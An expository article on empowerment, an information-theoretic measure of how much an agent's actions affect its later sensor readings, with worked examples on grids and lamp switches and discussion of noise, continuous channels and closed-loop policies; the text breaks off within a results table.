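# Empowerment as a measure of agency and its dependence on a predictable environment

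## What does empowerment measure?

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it later observes. The agent can be a robot, an animal, a person or software, as long as it can choose between actions and sense what follows. Empowerment is measured in bits, and an agent has zero bits if its choices make no difference to anything it will sense. It has one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two outcomes and tell them apart, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005. Researchers have since used it to drive simulated robots that have no reward to pursue, to model how people explore, and to study how much control people keep once AI systems act alongside them. In all of these uses, empowerment depends on how predictable the environment is, because an action must lead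 to its outcome reliably enough for the agent's choice to make a detectable difference to the result.

### A utility without a task

Engineers usually give an adaptive system a utility function, a rule that scores situations so the system can prefer some to others. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that every new task then needs a new function, designed and adjusted by hand. They wanted a single function that would work for any kind of body in any environment, and that an agent could compute from its immediate situation without knowing the whole world.

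*Empowerment*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives examples of things that provide more options as they increase: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, the money in a person's bank account and "mobility" in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player. Counting the available actions does not work as a general measure, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. The paper therefore uses information theory, which handles both complications.

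Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey chapter that shares the earlier paper's title, begin by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they decide this without comparing imagined lifetimes with and without one. The biological conjecture is that evolution gives animals too little feedback to teach the right behaviour for every situation, so a general preference for keeping options open would help them survive. Salge and colleagues list this among several hypotheses and say that the existing work is not yet a conclusive argument for any of them. The mathematics does not depend on the conjecture, because one can measure an agent's options whether or not any animal evolved to seek them.

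### The loop, and how much passes through it

The definition of empowerment starts from a loop of action and observation in discrete steps. At step *t*, the world is in some state *R<sub>t</sub>*, and the agent receives a sensor reading *S<sub>t</sub>* that depends on that state, then chooses an action *A<sub>t</sub>*. The state and action together determine the next state, or the probabilities of various next states, and the next sensor reading depends on that new state. Empowerment concerns the part of this loop that runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensor. Klyubin and colleagues treated that part as a communication channel, with the action as the signal sent and the later sensor reading as the signal received.

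Claude Shannon supplied the tools for measuring channels in 1948. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before one observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a fair eight-sided die three bits, and a coin that always lands heads zero. Conditional entropy, written *H(Y|X)*, is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once one knows *X*. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and so the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

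$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The mutual information between an action and its outcome measures how much of the variety in the outcome depends on the action. Suppose somebody sets a lamp's switch by tossing a coin. If the switch controls the lamp, the lamp's state has one bit of entropy, and knowing the switch position removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. If the bulb is dead, the lamp's state has no entropy and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is also zero if the lamp goes on and off at random regardless of the switch, because knowing the switch position then removes none of the lamp's entropy.

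There is a difficulty with using this number as it stands. Suppose that the wiring is perfect but nobody ever touches the switch. The lamp never changes, and the mutual information is zero, although anyone who wished to could turn it on. Channel capacity removes the dependence on what the sender happens to do, by taking the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

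Capacity depends only on how the channel maps actions to observations. It also has a direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Umbrellas and rain share information because people carry umbrellas when it rains, but handing out umbrellas does not change the weather. Finding the capacity from actions to observations requires setting the action independently of everything else and seeing how the sensor responds. Salge and colleagues build this kind of intervention into their definition of empowerment.

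### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading. For a single action and the reading that follows it,

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; S_{t+1})$$

and for a sequence of *n* actions,

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\ldots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\ldots,A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n})$$

The number *n* is the horizon. The formula treats a sequence of actions as a single choice, which the agent makes in advance and carries out without observing anything along the way (an "open-loop" sequence). The sensor is read only once, at the end. Most applications compute empowerment separately for each starting state, with every probability conditional on that state, so empowerment can be used to score places and situations.

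Later work has mostly generalized the 2005 formula while keeping its underlying idea. Capdepuy (2011) extended it to agents that respond to events as they act, according to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026). *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) then extended it to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations. The 2005 definition is still the usual starting point, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states it before adopting a closed-loop version.

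### A worked example on a grid

In a deterministic world, empowerment can be calculated by counting outcomes. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Csaky (2026) proves the same identity in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, on the condition that everything about the starting point that affects the outcome is held fixed, including what the agent cannot see.

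Klyubin and colleagues used a square grid. At each step the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses which cell it is in. Two steps give 5 × 5 = 25 sequences, but many of them end in the same place. Going north then east leads to the same cell as going east then north, and five different sequences bring the agent back to where it began. The starting cell, its four neighbours and the eight cells at a distance of two make 13 reachable cells, so the two-step empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.70 bits. An agent in the open can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps.

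If the agent starts in a corner, where a move into a wall leaves it in place, it can reach six cells in two steps: the corner itself, the two cells beside it and the three beyond those. Its empowerment therefore falls to 2.58 bits.

| Steps | Sequences | Cells reached in the open | Bits | Cells reached from a corner | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
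| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 | 21 | 4.39 |

Empowerment counts an outcome only if the agent's own sensor registers it. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with a box that the agent can push. When the sensor detects the box's position as well as the agent's, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because routes that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the sensor doesn't detect the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, although the box still moves as before. In an example from the companion paper, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any consequence, directly or indirectly, this influence adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

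Empowerment depends on the horizon as much as on the sensor. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a very long horizon, the differences between places can also disappear. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from any other, so all cells have the same value. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent finds no place better than any other. Computation also limits the horizon, because the number of action sequences grows as 5<sup>*n*</sup> and passes nine million at ten steps. The researcher therefore has to choose a horizon, and an empowerment figure means little unless that horizon is given.

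### What the agent could do, and what it does

Empowerment describes an agent's potential. To compute it, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, meaning the body and its surroundings. Two robots with identical bodies in identical places have the same empowerment (if computed from the true dynamics), even when one has an excellent controller and the other never moves.

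An agent need not follow the distribution over actions that attains the capacity, even though it looks like a policy, or rule for behaving. In the two-step grid, one such distribution picks a single route to each of the 13 cells and gives each route a probability of 1/13. An agent that followed it would wander. The 2005 papers describe the capacity-achieving distribution as the one an agent should follow to send as much information as possible to its own sensor, but agents are rarely trying to do that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it a device for scoring the state.

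Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, describe the rule that an empowerment-seeking agent follows. For each available action, the agent calculates the average empowerment of the states the action may lead to, then takes the action with the highest average. On the grid, such an agent would leave the corner and keep moving until the walls were beyond its horizon, after which it would have no reason to prefer one cell to another.

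The plain mutual information, which avoids the maximisation by assuming that the agent picks every action with equal probability, can understate how much choice the agent has over outcomes. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Under equal probabilities, the agent reaches the unusual state one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). That is close to zero, the value it would have if all 100 actions did the same thing. The capacity is about 0.69 nats, exactly one bit, which is the right figure for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

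The steps of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for finding a capacity, show this correction. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all actions, multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the more an action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and repeats. In this example, the first round multiplies the unusual action's weight by 100 and each of the others by 100/99. Rescaling then puts half of the total weight on the unusual action and half on the other 99 together, which already achieves the capacity.

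The error in the equal-probability figure can grow with the horizon. Jung and colleagues also computed both quantities for a world with three states, one of which is a dead end that the agent cannot leave. They report the results as an effective number of outcomes, where 2 means two fully distinct choices. For one of the other states, the capacity is 2 at every horizon, but the equal-probability figure falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps because most of the 32 possible action sequences end in the dead end.

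Capacity has its own drawback, though, because it counts an option however hard that option would be for the agent to find. Someone facing 100 unlabelled buttons, one of which opens a door, has one bit by capacity but about 0.08 bits if they press at random, and the smaller number may well describe their prospects better. The difference between the two figures comes from knowing which button to press.

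### Steering, and other senses of agency

Empowerment measures agency in the sense of the capacity to influence what happens. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as difference-making and includes a test in a simulated world whose state keeps changing but where the agent has only one available action. Empowerment there is zero at horizons of one, two and three steps, because the agent has no choice that could affect how the state changes.

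Empowerment measures less than most people mean by agency. Abel and colleagues treat influence over later observations as only half of agency. The other half is plasticity, an agent's capacity to be changed by what it observes. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. A machine that ignores its inputs would then not be an agent, however much its outputs could affect.

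Philosophers usually require still more for agency. Drawing on Donald Davidson's account of action, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, say that an agent's actions must rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and allow an observer to explain the actions in those terms. They use empowerment to distinguish simulated agents with low and high agency in a small maze. But the capacity formula contains no goals, so it leaves out the desires that make an action intentional on their account.

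A high empowerment value also doesn't mean that the agent chooses well. A patient who accepts a general anaesthetic gives up nearly all influence for an hour, usually for good reason. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a desired state if empowerment there is low. Empowerment is an even poorer measure of responsibility, which normally depends on what a person did and what they knew or ought to have known. Two bystanders at an accident may have the same empowerment even if one helps and the other walks on. At most, some ability to influence the outcome seems to be necessary for blame.

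### Three ways for an environment to be unpredictable

Being able to predict the world is different from being able to control it. An astronomer can forecast an eclipse to the second but cannot change it, while a child can work a light switch without being able to predict anything else in the house. Csaky constructs formal cases of both: perfect knowledge of a hidden variable with zero empowerment, and any amount of empowerment with no knowledge of the hidden variable. Whether empowerment needs a predictable environment therefore depends on what makes the environment unpredictable. There are at least three possible sources of unpredictability, and they affect the measure differently.

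The dynamics may be random, so that the same action in the same state can lead to different results, which could not be predicted with certainty even with more knowledge. In Jung and colleagues' example of a simulated taxi, each attempted move has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a random one. This randomness is part of the channel, and it lowers the capacity when it makes the outcomes of different actions harder to tell apart.

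Even in a perfectly regular world, an agent may not know the regularity or which state it is in. Suppose that pushing a switch up turns the lamp on in one room and off in another, and that the agent cannot tell which room it has entered. If both rooms are equally likely, then given what the agent knows, the lamp is as likely to be on as off whatever the agent does, and the channel computed from that information has zero capacity. If the agent knows the room, the capacity is one bit. An agent can also overestimate its empowerment, for example by believing that a dead switch works. These cases require a distinction between objective empowerment, computed from the true dynamics, and subjective empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about them. Klyubin and colleagues drew a narrower version of this distinction in 2008, between full information about the state of the world and the information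 available through the agent's own sensors.

Finally, outcomes may be sensitive to small differences. Prediction can then fail even when the rules are fixed and fully known, because a difference too small to measure at the start becomes a large one later. Csaky's framework treats apparent randomness in a deterministic world partly as uncertainty about initial conditions. Sensitivity can also help an agent. Chen and Prokopenko describe magnets near a critical point, where even a weak applied field produces a large change in magnetisation. This is a different phenomenon from chaos, but here too sensitivity can either help or hinder an agent. For example, a person can choose which way a pencil balanced on its point falls by nudging it lightly, but an unnoticed draught can determine the direction just as easily.

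## How much does noise reduce empowerment?

Noise reduces empowerment to the extent that it hides the agent's choice of action from the agent's own later sensor reading. A very noisy world can leave an agent's empowerment untouched, and a world without any noise can leave the agent with none. Both facts follow from the formula for mutual information, applied to the action *A* and the later sensor reading *S*:

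$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Empowerment is the maximum of this difference. It is high when outcomes vary a lot from one action to another (the first term) but little once the action is fixed (the second term).

Empowerment therefore depends on how predictable the outcome is once the action is known. If anyone can forecast the outcome without knowing the action, the first term is close to zero and the agent has nothing to influence.

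### Four rooms with one switch

Of the four rooms below, the first three vary the earlier example of a lamp and its switch, and the fourth adds a second lamp. The agent's sensor registers every lamp in the room. The agent sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, which is the best input distribution in any room where the switch has an effect.

| Room | Uncertainty without knowing the action (bits) | Uncertainty knowing the action (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
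|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is always on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp flickers at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The switch controls the lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The switch controls one lamp, and a second lamp flickers at random | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has no influence in either room, though the first is perfectly predictable and the second is completely unpredictable. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, connect empowerment with the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness. By their summary, people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have no results, as in the first room, or random results, as in the second.

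In the third room, an outsider can predict the lamp no better than by tossing a coin, but the agent can predict it perfectly because the agent sets it. Csaky includes a formal case of this kind, in which an agent predicts a variable without error by overwriting it first, but learns nothing about the hidden state of the world. An agent may therefore predict well because it has control, knowledge, or both.

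The fourth room is the least predictable, yet the agent still has its full bit. Salge and colleagues observe that aspects of the world that the agent cannot influence can be left out of the calculation without changing the result. This holds here because the sensor tells the two lamps apart. Suppose the agent has only a light meter, which registers how many lamps are lit. A reading of two means the switch is up and zero means it is down, but half of the time the meter reads one, which is equally likely with either position. Empowerment therefore falls to half a bit. If the sensor registers only whether the two lamps match, empowerment is zero, because a match is equally likely whatever the agent does. The switch and the random lamp are the same in all these cases, so the noise reduces empowerment only when the sensor mixes it with the effect of the action.

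### A switch that sometimes fails

Noise in the switch itself is harder to ignore. Suppose that the lamp does the opposite of what the switch position calls for with probability *p*, independently each time. Once one knows the switch position, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is that of a biased coin:

$$h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is the same for both positions, so it does not depend on how the agent chooses. The agent can only maximise the other term, *H(S)*, which reaches one bit when the agent uses both positions equally often. The capacity is therefore

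$$C = 1 - h_2(p)$$

With *p* = 0.1, the two parts of *h*<sub>2</sub> are 0.332 and 0.137, which add up to 0.469 and leave an empowerment of 0.53 bits. A switch that works nine times out of ten therefore has nearly half a bit less empowerment than a perfectly reliable one. Empowerment falls fastest near perfect reliability. Raising the failure rate from 0 to 1 per cent reduces it by 0.08 bits, while raising the rate from 40 to 50 per cent reduces it by only 0.03 bits.

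By Shannon's theorem, these figures measure how much information can be sent reliably per use over a long series of uses, not the chance that a single use succeeds. Someone sending messages with the switch could get about 531 bits through in 1,000 pushes with hardly any error, by adding enough redundancy to make up for the failures. For someone who wants to turn on the lamp once, the relevant figure is the 90 per cent chance that it comes on, or a higher chance if they can look at the lamp and try again, which the open-loop formula does not allow.

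At *p* = 0.5 the lamp is independent of the switch and empowerment is zero. Above 0.5 empowerment rises again, returning to a full bit at *p* = 1. A switch that always does the opposite is as useful as an ordinary one to an agent that knows about the reversal. Reliable reversal does not reduce empowerment because the formula contains no goals, but a measure that refers to a person's goals may count it as a loss.

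The size of the loss also depends on how a failure affects the lamp. The second and third columns below give the capacities of two other standard channels. In the second, the Z-channel, only the "on" position can fail, leaving the lamp off. In the third, the erasure channel, either position can fail, but a failure makes the lamp blink, which the sensor can distinguish from both "on" and "off".

| Chance of failure | Lamp does the opposite (bits) | Only "on" fails (bits) | Lamp blinks on failure (bits) |
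|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a failure rate of one half, empowerment can be anywhere from zero to half a bit. If only "on" can fail, a lit lamp shows that the agent pushed the switch up, even when half of those attempts fail. Empowerment is higher still if the lamp blinks whenever an attempt fails, because every failure is then recognizable. To determine an agent's empowerment, one must therefore know how often its actions fail and also what happens, and what the agent senses, when they do.

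### Reachability and controllability

With more than two outcomes, noise also raises the question of how to weigh the number of options against their reliability. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish two ways an agent can be badly placed. It may lack reachability, meaning its actions lead to only a few different states, or controllability, meaning noise interferes with its influence on which state results. In a deterministic world only reachability matters, so counting cells was enough on the grid.

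The term "controllability" comes from engineering. According to *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, it concerns what the channel through which a controller acts makes possible and what it limits, while its counterpart, observability, concerns which states can be estimated through a given sensor. In the classical theory both are counts of dimensions, as Salge and colleagues point out in their survey chapter, whereas empowerment combines them in a single quantity that can be zero or any positive number. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) similarly treats the set of reachable states as the output of a channel and examines how many control signals remain distinguishable there.

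An agent that can move in four directions on an open grid has two bits of one-step empowerment if its moves always succeed. Suppose each move instead has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by one of the four moves at random. The agent then goes where it intended 85 per cent of the time and to each of the other three cells 5 per cent of the time. Its empowerment falls to 1.15 bits, the equivalent of about 2.2 fully reliable outcomes. It can still reach all four cells, so the whole loss comes from its reduced control over which one it reaches.

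*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can reliably reach either of two places with one that can aim for any of three but often lands in the wrong one. The reliable agent has higher empowerment. In a simple version of this comparison, the unreliable agent hits its target with a fixed probability and otherwise lands in either of the other two places with equal probability. At a hit rate of 80 per cent, its empowerment is 0.66 bits, compared with one bit for the reliable agent. It needs a hit rate of about 90 per cent to match the reliable agent.

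Ji and colleagues show that the three unreliable options can serve an agent better than the reliable pair if it will learn later which places are worth reaching. Suppose the value of each place is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent sees these values before it chooses. It can expect an average value of 0.56 with two reliable options and 0.59 with three options at 80 per cent, even though the three options give it a third less empowerment. This is because confusion between outcomes reduces empowerment sharply, while misses reduce the average payoff only in proportion to their frequency. Ji and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states and no reason to favour any of them, empowerment sets a lower bound on this kind of adaptability, but the bound does not determine which of two positions is more adaptable.

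The same paper also describes the effect of noise geometrically. An observer who doesn't know which action the agent has chosen must use one forecast for all of them. The forecast's error for each action is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the outcome using the forecast instead of the true distribution. If the observer chooses the forecast whose largest error is as small as possible, that error equals the agent's empowerment. For the switch that fails one time in ten, this forecast gives light and dark equal chances, and the error is 0.53 bits whichever way the agent pushes. More noise makes the outcome distributions for the different actions more alike, so a single forecast can fit them all more closely and empowerment is lower.

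Adding an unreliable action to an agent's repertoire cannot reduce its empowerment if the existing actions stay the same, because the maximisation can give the new action a weight of zero. For example, an agent with a working lamp switch still has one bit of empowerment after the room gains a button that sets the lamp at random.

Noise can remove an agent's safe options as well as blur their results. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* varies noise and repair cost in a small simulated ring-shaped world where the agent must maintain itself. As both increase, the agent can stay within safe limits from fewer states, and two-step empowerment, calculated over the feasible actions, collapses along the same boundary. Giving the agent a skill that reduces slipping raises its empowerment. This is a toy model with a very short horizon, but it illustrates an effect missing from the switch example, where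 the agent can keep pushing indefinitely without penalty.

### Why continuous worlds need some noise

So far, noise has only lowered empowerment or left it unchanged. But when actions and sensors take continuous values, some noise is necessary for empowerment to be finite. A single real number can carry unlimited information in its decimal places, so an agent that could set a quantity and read it back with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment, as Salge and colleagues explain in the survey chapter.

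The usual remedy assumes that the sensor reading is the action multiplied by some constant, plus noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and limits how large the actions can be on average. If *P* is the variance that the agent can produce in the reading and *N* is the variance of the noise, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

A ratio of 3 gives one bit of empowerment, 15 gives two bits and 63 gives three. Once the ratio is large, halving the typical size of the noise adds about one more bit, and empowerment grows without limit as the noise shrinks towards zero.

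If a model assumes too little noise, an agent can have high empowerment even when its actions make only trivial differences. A robot arm that could stop at any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre would have nearly 20 bits of empowerment but still could not reach a cup on the table. Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this: in a continuous world, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment while all of its outcomes lie inside an arbitrarily small region, so a goal whose value changes smoothly from place to place gives it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Choosing the noise level in a continuous model therefore means deciding how large a difference must be to count towards empowerment.

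### A neighbour that moves at random

In 2013, Salge and colleagues applied this Gaussian method to noise from another agent, a source that matters in practice. Earlier versions assumed the same noise everywhere, but theirs let the noise depend on the starting state, so that an agent could have less empowerment near an unpredictable neighbour than far from one.

The simulated world is a flat plane with two disc-shaped agents, each with a radius of 0.15 metres. At every step, which lasts one second, an agent can turn by up to 45 degrees in either direction and then accelerates at a constant rate, so its only choice is its heading. Friction removes 5 per cent of its speed per step. When the discs overlap, they push each other apart with a force that grows with the overlap. The first agent, whose empowerment the authors measured, always starts out heading north-east, and the authors varied its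 starting position across a square two metres wide. The second agent always starts at the same point in the north-eastern part of the square. Salge and colleagues compared three versions of it:

- a random agent, which heads south-west at first and picks a new turn at random at every step;
- a predictable agent, which moves south-west in a straight line, as the first agent's model correctly assumes;
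- an immovable agent, which stays where it is like a pillar, although the first agent still bounces off it.

The paper calculates four-step empowerment. It allows five possible turns per step, which gives 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 sequences, and simulates each sequence ten times from each starting position. The ten repetitions differ only when the second agent is random. Each of the 6,250 runs per starting position produces eight numbers: the first agent's four turns, and two numbers each for its final position and velocity.

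From these numbers they calculated how each of the eight quantities varies with the others. This gives a linear rule that predicts the final position and velocity from the four turns, and the method treats the prediction error as noise. They then converted the problem into independent channels, each with its own signal-to-noise ratio, and divided a fixed amount of action variance among them, starting with the one with the highest ratio. The sum of the channel capacities is the estimate of empowerment.

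Empowerment was the same at every starting position from which the agents could not meet within four steps. It was sometimes higher where they were certain to collide, because discs that start deeply overlapped fly apart fast, and the first agent can partly steer the extra speed. Salge and colleagues compare this to starting a bicycle ride at the top of a hill. The gain was smaller with the random agent, because the first agent was less able to predict where the push would send it.

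The most informative starting positions are south-west of the second agent, where a collision is possible but not certain. With the random agent, empowerment there dropped substantially. With the predictable agent it dropped much less, and with the immovable one only slightly, even though collisions happened in all three versions. The authors conclude that the other agent's unpredictability, rather than the collision, is the main cause of the loss.

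They then had the first agent take, at each step, whichever of five turns led to the state with the highest four-step empowerment. When the second agent moved in a straight line, most of the first agent's paths ended in a collision. When the second agent moved at random, only three of the paths shown did. The first agent used the same rule in both cases, and nobody had programmed it to avoid anything.

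This is good evidence that an empowerment maximiser can treat an unpredictable neighbour as something to avoid. It is weaker evidence about how much empowerment such a neighbour takes away, partly because of how the method handles noise. Nothing is random in the predictable and immovable versions, so the "noise" there can only be the part of the outcome that a straight-line rule fails to fit, and such a rule fits bounces badly. Some of the measured loss in all three versions may therefore come from the approximation. The method also assigns a single noise level to all 625 sequences from a given starting position. An exact capacity calculation could give more weight to the sequences that avoid the other agent, as with the unreliable button, so the estimate may exaggerate the loss where a collision is avoidable.

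The choice of sensor matters too. Salge and colleagues measured only the first agent's influence on its own position and velocity. If they had included the second agent's position, pushing that agent would have counted as influence, as pushing the movable box did on the grid. Colliding with a predictable second agent might then have raised empowerment.

The paper stresses that the behaviour depends on the physics of its model, in which collisions do no damage. If collisions broke motors or reduced speed, an empowerment maximiser would avoid them with any neighbour. The paper also accepts that a purpose-built algorithm would be better for a designer who only wants to avoid obstacles. It claims that empowerment is more general, since the same principle can also be used to balance pendulums and find central positions in mazes.

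Salge and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a person around to help. Reachability would keep the robot out of dead ends, and controllability would keep it at a distance from people, on the assumption that they are hard to predict. The robot's calculation depends on how well its model predicts people's movements, whether or not those movements are truly random. The simulation suggests that a robot relying on empowerment alone might give an erratic pedestrian plenty of room but drive straight into one who walked in a steady line. For designers who want strict avoidance, Salge and colleagues propose altering the robot's model of the world so that it predicts the robot will break down whenever it hits something.

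## What changes when the agent can react to surprises?

An agent that can notice a failure and respond to it often has more control than the standard formula indicates. For example, a lamp starts dark and has an unreliable switch. Each push of the switch has a 90 per cent chance of lighting the lamp and otherwise leaves it dark, even if it was lit before. The agent has two steps, and at each step it can push the switch or leave the lamp as it is. No sequence of actions chosen in advance gives more than a 90 per cent chance that the lamp ends up lit, so the two-step empowerment is 0.76 bits. If the agent can look at the lamp after the first push, and push again only if it is dark, the probability rises to 99 per cent and empowerment to 0.96 bits.

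The first figure is open-loop empowerment, where the actions are fixed in advance. The second is closed-loop empowerment, which considers policies that choose each action based on what the agent has observed so far. Salge and colleagues noted in their survey chapter that most existing work, including their own collision experiment, used the open-loop form. Catenacci Volpi and Polani also treat it as the standard definition in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*.

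Fixed action sequences do worse as they get longer, because each surprise makes the remaining actions less suitable. As Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra point out in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), people cross a city quite safely, but they would almost certainly be run over if they chose every step before setting out. The open-loop formula considers only such fixed plans, so it gives a person very little influence over where they will be in an hour. In a deterministic world, the open-loop and closed-loop formulas give the same value for influence over the final state, because the agent can work out every observation beforehand and any policy amounts to a fixed sequence.

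### A coin and an exclusive-or

In the lamp example, reacting improves control that the agent already has. Reacting can also create control where fixed actions give none. Suppose the agent sees a coin land on 0 or 1, then picks 0 or 1 itself. The final state is the exclusive-or of the two numbers, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, uses the same rule, with a random environment state in place of the coin.

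If the agent must choose its action before the toss, the final state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it picks, so its empowerment is zero. The same was true in the room where the sensor registered only whether two lamps matched.

If the agent can wait to see the coin, it has four policies: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy the coin or pick the opposite. The first two still leave the final state to chance, but copying the coin always produces 0 and picking the opposite always produces 1. The agent can therefore determine the final state by choosing between the last two, which gives it one bit of empowerment. The input to the channel is now the choice of policy. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) lists a policy as one way of defining the behaviour an agent selects, alongside a fixed sequence of actions.

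The policy works because the agent sees the coin before acting and has a response that cancels either result. If the agent saw the coin only after acting, its influence on the final state would be zero again.

The result also depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome includes the coin as well as the final state, even an action fixed in advance gives one bit, because anyone who sees both can work out what the agent picked. Capdepuy calls such a channel "interleaved", meaning that its output includes the readings along the way. The interleaved figure is still one bit if the coin appears only after the action, when the agent cannot steer the final state at all. It shows that the action leaves a recognisable trace in the whole course of events, which is weaker than being able to bring about a chosen result. A closed-loop figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which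 observations it includes.

### Directed information

Ordinary mutual information can overstate an agent's influence once the agent reacts to what it observes, because its actions and observations may share information even if the actions have no effect. Suppose a coin toss turns a lamp on or off at the first step, and the lamp then stays as it is. The agent looks at the lamp and moves a disconnected switch to match. The switch position and the lamp's later state now share one bit, although the agent has no influence over the lamp.

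Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. For *n* actions and the observation that follows each of them, Abel and colleagues give it as

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. In the example, the first look at the lamp already predicts the second, so the switch adds nothing and the directed information is zero.

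A conservation law states that the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions. For the disconnected switch, the whole bit flows from the lamp to the agent. Without feedback, the flow from observations to actions is zero, so the directed information from actions to observations equals the mutual information.

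Capdepuy brought directed information into the study of empowerment. As Abel and colleagues describe it, his closed-loop version uses directed information in place of mutual information. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* gives an equivalent sum for Capdepuy's measure.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop form of empowerment that counts every state along the way. It is never smaller than open-loop empowerment for the final state, because the policies it considers include fixed sequences and the trajectory includes the final state. They call it the most generous choice for measuring influence. On the deterministic grid from the first section, an agent in the open can make 25 different two-step journeys, which end in only 13 different cells, so the trajectory form gives 4.64 bits where the original gives 3.70. This difference comes entirely from counting the route as well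 as the destination, not from feedback.

### Learning policies that react

In 2016, Gregor and colleagues made closed-loop empowerment practical for learning agents. They worked with options, which are policies that include a decision to stop, and measured the mutual information between the agent's option and the state in which it ends. During training, the agent receives more reward the more easily a second learned function can infer the option from the final state. Options that end in the same state receive little reward because the function can't tell them apart.

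One of Gregor and colleagues' test worlds is a narrow corridor leading to an open square, whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down moves. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent that does not look soon loses track of which colour it is on. The exact open-loop empowerment they calculated for one to six steps was low inside the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks can cross the square safely, and they state that its closed-loop empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps.

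They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in ordinary grid worlds where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. The results below are effective numbers of reachable states.

| World | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

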